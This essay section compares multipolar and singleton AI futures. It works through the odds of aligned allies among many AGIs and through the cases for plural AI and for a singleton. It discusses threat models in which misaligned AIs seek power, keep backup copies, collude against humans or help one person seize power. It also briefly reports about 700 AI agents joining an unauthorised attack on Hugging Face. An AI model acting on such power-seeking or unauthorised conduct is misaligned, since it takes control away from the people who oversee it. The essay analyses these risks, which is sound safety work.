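The new title leaves out "singleton" because a night watchman that only prevented war would satisfy the fine print, but it is debatable whether it would be a singleton. Someone who also cares about taxes and territory would need a wider scope and a stricter test of control.

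The date matters because a forecaster who expects many powers at first and one later needs a separate probability for each period. Duration is harder to choose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as including the ability to keep it indefinitely, but nobody can check on a given date whether an advantage will last forever. A five-year requirement excludes brief leads and can still be checked.

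Resolving these questions would still take some judgement, because inspectors could miss a hidden weapon, and a government with a monopoly on force could falsify the growth figures or stop publishing them. Metaculus advises question writers to say what happens if a data source disappears. The fine print should therefore name other sources and a panel to settle disputes, although a world dictator could silence the panel too.

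Under the new question, Monopoly and Treaty can both lead to a yes. Leaving aside rebellions and failures of deterrence, Ines's forecast is 35% and Omar's is 40% before they consider duration. Suppose both think that control would meet the five-year requirement in 80% of Monopoly worlds but only 50% of Treaty worlds, because governments may take years to hand over their weapons. Ines's forecast is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.5 × 20% = 22%, and Omar's is 0.8 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 30.5%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 8.5, and all of it now comes from their beliefs about the future.

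## Whether many poles are safer than one

People who agree on how many poles there will be may still disagree about whether that number is safe. Some writers expect several superintelligences to protect humanity better than one would, while others think only a single authority could prevent wars and reckless races. They disagree partly because some are counting AI systems and others are counting whoever controls them.

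Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for many AIs with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, which here means that it shares humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is on humanity's side. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second future. Their conclusion rests on five premises:

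1. Each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, however many there are.
2. A sole survivor is as likely to be aligned as any other AGI.
3. The alignment of one AGI is independent of the alignment of the others.
4. A minority of aligned AGIs can protect humans from the rest.
5. The AGIs don't fight so much that humans die in the crossfire.

### Ten AIs or ten copies

Suppose ten AGIs survive, each with a 10% chance of being aligned. If their alignment is independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%. If the ten are copies of one lineage and share its values, there is a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so the chance of at least one aligned AI is the same as with a single AI. The expected share of aligned AIs is 10% in both cases, but ten independent AIs would usually include at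 most two aligned ones.

Real AIs would probably fall between these extremes. The formula that Kohli used for AI judges also gives the effective number of independent chances at alignment:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of AIs and r is the average correlation in alignment between pairs of them. If N is 10 and r is 0.5, the result is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

Suppose, for example, that there are five copies of each of two independent lineages. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are from the same lineage and 25 are from different ones, so r is 20/45. The formula then gives exactly 2, the number of lineages, and the chance of at least one ally is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

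The effective number doesn't always determine the chance of an ally. An effective number of 1.8 suggests a chance of about 17%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten developers use the same method and succeed or fail together, and that otherwise their results are independent. The correlation is again 0.5, so the effective number is still 1.8, but the chance of an ally is about 38%, the average of 10% if they share a method and 65% if they don't.

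Nobody has measured r, the correlation between alignment outcomes in different AIs. Models from different companies make similar mistakes on test questions, but that doesn't show that they have similar values. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that all developers face the same difficulty of alignment, which could make them more likely to succeed or fail together. Developers also have a reason to copy the leader's successful method, since a failed training run is expensive. Fine-tuning for different owners and jobs might make the AIs less alike.

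The 10% could mean that each AI independently has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. Or it could mean that we are 90% sure the method everyone uses doesn't work, in which case building more AIs with that method gives humanity no extra chances.

### How many allies are enough?

Even with independent AIs, a 65% chance of one ally is only useful if one ally is enough.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance if independent | Chance if copies |
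|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 10% |

If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned and humanity needs three allies among ten, a single AI or ten copies of it would be safer than ten independent AIs. Out of 1,000 independent AIs, between 70 and 130 would almost certainly be aligned. Humans would almost certainly be safe if a tenth is enough to protect them and almost certainly unsafe if it isn't, in which case a single AI, with its 10% chance of being aligned, would have been better.

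The same arithmetic can also make many poles more dangerous than one. Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, and one misaligned AI is enough to kill everyone. The chance of at least one misaligned AI is 10% with a single AI or ten copies of it, but about 65% with ten AIs whose chances of being aligned are independent. Carlsmith similarly argues that the more actors can build powerful AI, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be careless, overconfident or willing to take the risk. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several AGIs would gain by seizing power, some conflict is unavoidable.

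Having many independent AIs is safer if one friendly AI can save humanity, and more dangerous if one hostile AI can destroy it. Which is true depends mostly on whether attack or defence is easier.

### Could a minority protect humans?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could keep some influence as part of a coalition even if most AIs were misaligned, much as small states gain influence by joining larger ones. This works best when the stronger parties are divided. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs and only one is aligned. If the other nine split into camps of five and four, the aligned AI can join the four to match the larger camp, so both camps have a reason to offer it good terms. If the nine act together, they don't need it. Rivals do sometimes cooperate at a weaker party's expense, as Russia, Prussia and Austria, who were often rivals, did when they divided all of Poland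 among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

Whether the nine would combine depends on how well AIs can bargain, and the two halves of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper are hard to reconcile on this point. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that AGIs won't avoid conflict by bargaining, partly because neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. If that is right, humans have little reason to trust a misaligned AI's promise to protect them. But if AIs can make deals they will keep, the nine can make one that leaves humans out. Designers might build aligned AIs to tell the truth and keep their word, which would help those AIs trust one another but wouldn't make misaligned AIs trustworthy.

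An aligned minority might do better by threatening enough damage to deter an attack. But it would have to carry out the threat without killing the people it was protecting. Carlsmith notes that AIs may survive conditions that humans can't, such as a biological attack, and may be able to keep backup copies of themselves. The misaligned side would therefore have less to lose.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention an "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints that make an AI safe could make it slightly less capable. If the AIs fought until only one was left, this would push the winner's chance of being aligned below 10%, which strengthens the case for many poles. But it would also weaken humanity's allies in a world with many poles. If one of ten equal AIs is aligned and doubles its strength every 15 months while the other nine double theirs every 12, its share of the total falls from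 10% to under 3% in ten years.

War between AIs is a danger even if humanity's AI allies are strong. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs, and concede that a single AI may be safer if such conflict is likely enough. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being an ally, and one ally is enough to save humanity unless the AIs fight a war that kills everyone. Ten independent AIs have about a 65% chance of including an ally, so they are safer than a single AI as long as the chance of that war is below about 85%, because 15% of 65% is about 10%. If the AIs are correlated and the chance of at least one ally is only 17%, the limit falls to about 40%.

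Having many poles could also lead to harms other than extinction. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, worries that AIs with different goals might threaten to torture people or other beings to get their way, and might carry out the threats. A single AI would have no rivals to threaten this way.

### When more developers mean less care

The 10% might not stay at 10% as the number of AIs grows. A developer with rivals close behind has less time for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety. Differences between AIs could also make safety work harder. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor a more varied population because it makes one AI less likely to disable all the rest, but they admit that a method that aligns one kind of AI might not align another.

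Suppose one unhurried developer has a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, while ten developers in a race have a 3% chance each. Even if the ten succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 26%. The thought experiment favours many AIs only if competition doesn't reduce each developer's chance too much. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete without racing to the bottom, possibly because regulation, the market and legal liability keep standards up.

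Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wants to keep open a related option called "plan C". Safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) replies that this is functionally the same as racing openly for dominance, since both plans assume that "we are the good guys". Plan C requires one or a few companies to have exclusive access to the most dangerous AI for a while, though it doesn't require a singleton. Davidson and colleagues describe this kind of exclusive access as a route to a coup.

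### Naam's case for plural AI

The technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is more afraid of concentrated power than of runaway AI. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a "Singleton" world, which depends on one perfectly designed superintelligence, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to many powerful AIs. He expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world, as with earlier technologies, but thinks it would avoid the concentration of power that caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes. He thinks more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, whereas people who fear runaway AI rely largely on thought experiments.

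His history is persuasive about human governments, but the evidence about AI is no longer limited to thought experiments. In the same month that he wrote, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. That attack was nowhere near an extinction risk, and it doesn't show that a singleton would be safer.

In an interview he republished in November as *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), Naam gives three reasons for his view. Broad access lets people find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Competition between laboratories makes a monopoly less likely, especially if some publish their models' weights. And people can use different AIs to check one another.

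Each reason depends on a different count, so a world could be plural in one of these ways without being plural in the others. Broad access depends on the number of *users*. A billion people could defend themselves with one company's AI, but only until the company cut them off. Competition depends on the number of *companies*. Ten rival companies could prevent a monopoly even if none of them let the public use its best model. Checking depends on the number of *independent lineages*, because AIs from separate companies are poor checks on one another if they make the same mistakes.

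The main reply is that broad access helps attackers as well as defenders. Dickens argues that if attacking is easier than defending, people with bad intentions could do catastrophic damage with a personal superintelligence. Rod Deyo made the same point in a reader comment on Naam's July article, imagining a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

A few attackers might be enough to cause mass death. If one person in a million wanted to, there would be about 8,000 such people. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded that year would be about 55%. Defenders would have to cut each attacker's chance to one in ten million to bring that overall chance below 0.1%. That may be more realistic for software than for disease, because a patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while vaccinating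 millions of people takes months.

Naam answers that the proposed remedies for misuse could lead to totalitarianism. He would change his preference if he believed that an AI model could pose a material extinction risk by itself, so part of the disagreement is factual. But that exception seems to leave out a person who uses an AI to design a plague.

Dickens also asks how everyone would get a superintelligence, since whoever built the first one could decide to keep it. One possible answer is to go in small steps:

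1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better one, too weak to defeat all the existing assistants combined.
3. Give everyone the better one, and repeat.

A developer that kept the new version would then face a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the problem and would much rather pause AI development. The plan would need a binding international agreement to keep each step small, and some way to shut down data centres that broke the agreement. A world with billions of AI holders might therefore depend on a single authority over AI progress to stay multipolar in almost every other respect.

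### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Naam's singleton is a superintelligence built by whoever got there first. Bostrom's case for a good singleton also covers other kinds, such as a world republic. He lists four problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve:

- Arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war.
- A race to colonise space, which could burn up resources that everyone might have shared. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson that predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
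- Extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources.
- Evolution towards a terrible future, if the beings that spread fastest are not the ones that make life worth living. A singleton could change which traits helped them spread.

The inequality problem is a surprising item on this list, because the lucky state or person might also form a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton set up in advance could distribute the benefits more fairly than one won in a race. He is comparing two worlds with one pole each, so the number of poles can't explain why one is better.

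All four problems concern the number of agencies that can act independently at the highest level. Many governments could solve them if they were bound tightly enough to pass the tests for a coalition acting as one. They could keep their own AIs, so the argument doesn't require a single AI. A single AI wouldn't be enough either, since governments sharing control of it could still quarrel over what it should do.

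Some people argue for a single AI because they think one well-aligned system is easier to check than many interacting ones. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) replies that such a system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms once in use. Designers who had ignored those interactions would discover the problems when they were hardest to fix. But the paper accepts that decentralisation guarantees nothing on its own.

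Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton that went bad would have no healthier neighbours. East Germany, by contrast, bordered West Germany. Millions of people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and West Germany remained a visible example of a better system until the Wall fell. A good singleton might reduce the danger by preserving a variety of societies within its borders, but it could abolish them if it later went bad.

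Making a singleton democratic would help, but it might not be enough. Dickens distinguishes giving many people their own AI from putting one AI under a democratic government, because a majority could use that AI to force everyone else to live as it wanted. Control of the government would also be enormously valuable, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that fierce competition for control of a single organisation tends to favour ruthless people.

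Moving from many poles to one could be dangerous even if the singleton turned out well. The same article warns that rivals might launch a catastrophic first strike if they thought someone was about to take over. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over apparently harmless research, but less hard if one of them could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. Bostrom similarly sees danger in forming a singleton by force, and adds that trying to prevent one can also do harm.

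### Losing control to one AI or to many

Naam and Bostrom both mostly describe worlds in which humans can still share power. Carlsmith is concerned that humans could permanently lose power, either to one misaligned AI or to many competing AIs. Either would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that this happens by 2070, about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later, covers both cases.

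Carlsmith compares this with the position of chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are still at humanity's mercy. They are endangered even though they have some human allies, who run reserves and campaign against hunting. Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, because people can influence how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

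Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power in ways their designers didn't intend and also drove most scientific and economic growth. Neither condition depends on how many AIs there are. The number could still affect how a struggle for power went, since a misaligned AI might join forces with other AIs or have to contend with them as well as with humans.

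Having many AIs doesn't guarantee many human controllers. Amadori and colleagues imagine one person with access to millions of superintelligent systems, all helping that person seize power. If the systems were perfectly obedient, almost every human would have lost control to that person rather than to AI.

The risks of war, tyranny, correlated failure and loss of human control therefore require different counts of poles. The last column of this table gives each count for a world in which fifty governments run copies of one AI lineage and the copies obey them.

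| Concern | What to count | How the number matters | Fifty governments, one lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Controllers able to fight one another, with a coalition acting as one counted once | One pole has no equal to fight, but a struggle to become the only pole could start a war | Fifty, if they have no binding alliance |
| Tyranny | People or groups able to resist a ruler or shelter those who flee | More of them give people more protection | Fifty governments, but perhaps nobody who can resist a government inside its own country |
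| Correlated failure | Effective number of independent lineages | More of them make it less likely that all fail together, but more likely that at least one fails | One |
| Loss of human control | Humans or human institutions able to stop or redirect the AIs | At zero, the number of AIs makes little difference to who is in charge | Fifty while the copies obey, and none if they successfully rebel together |
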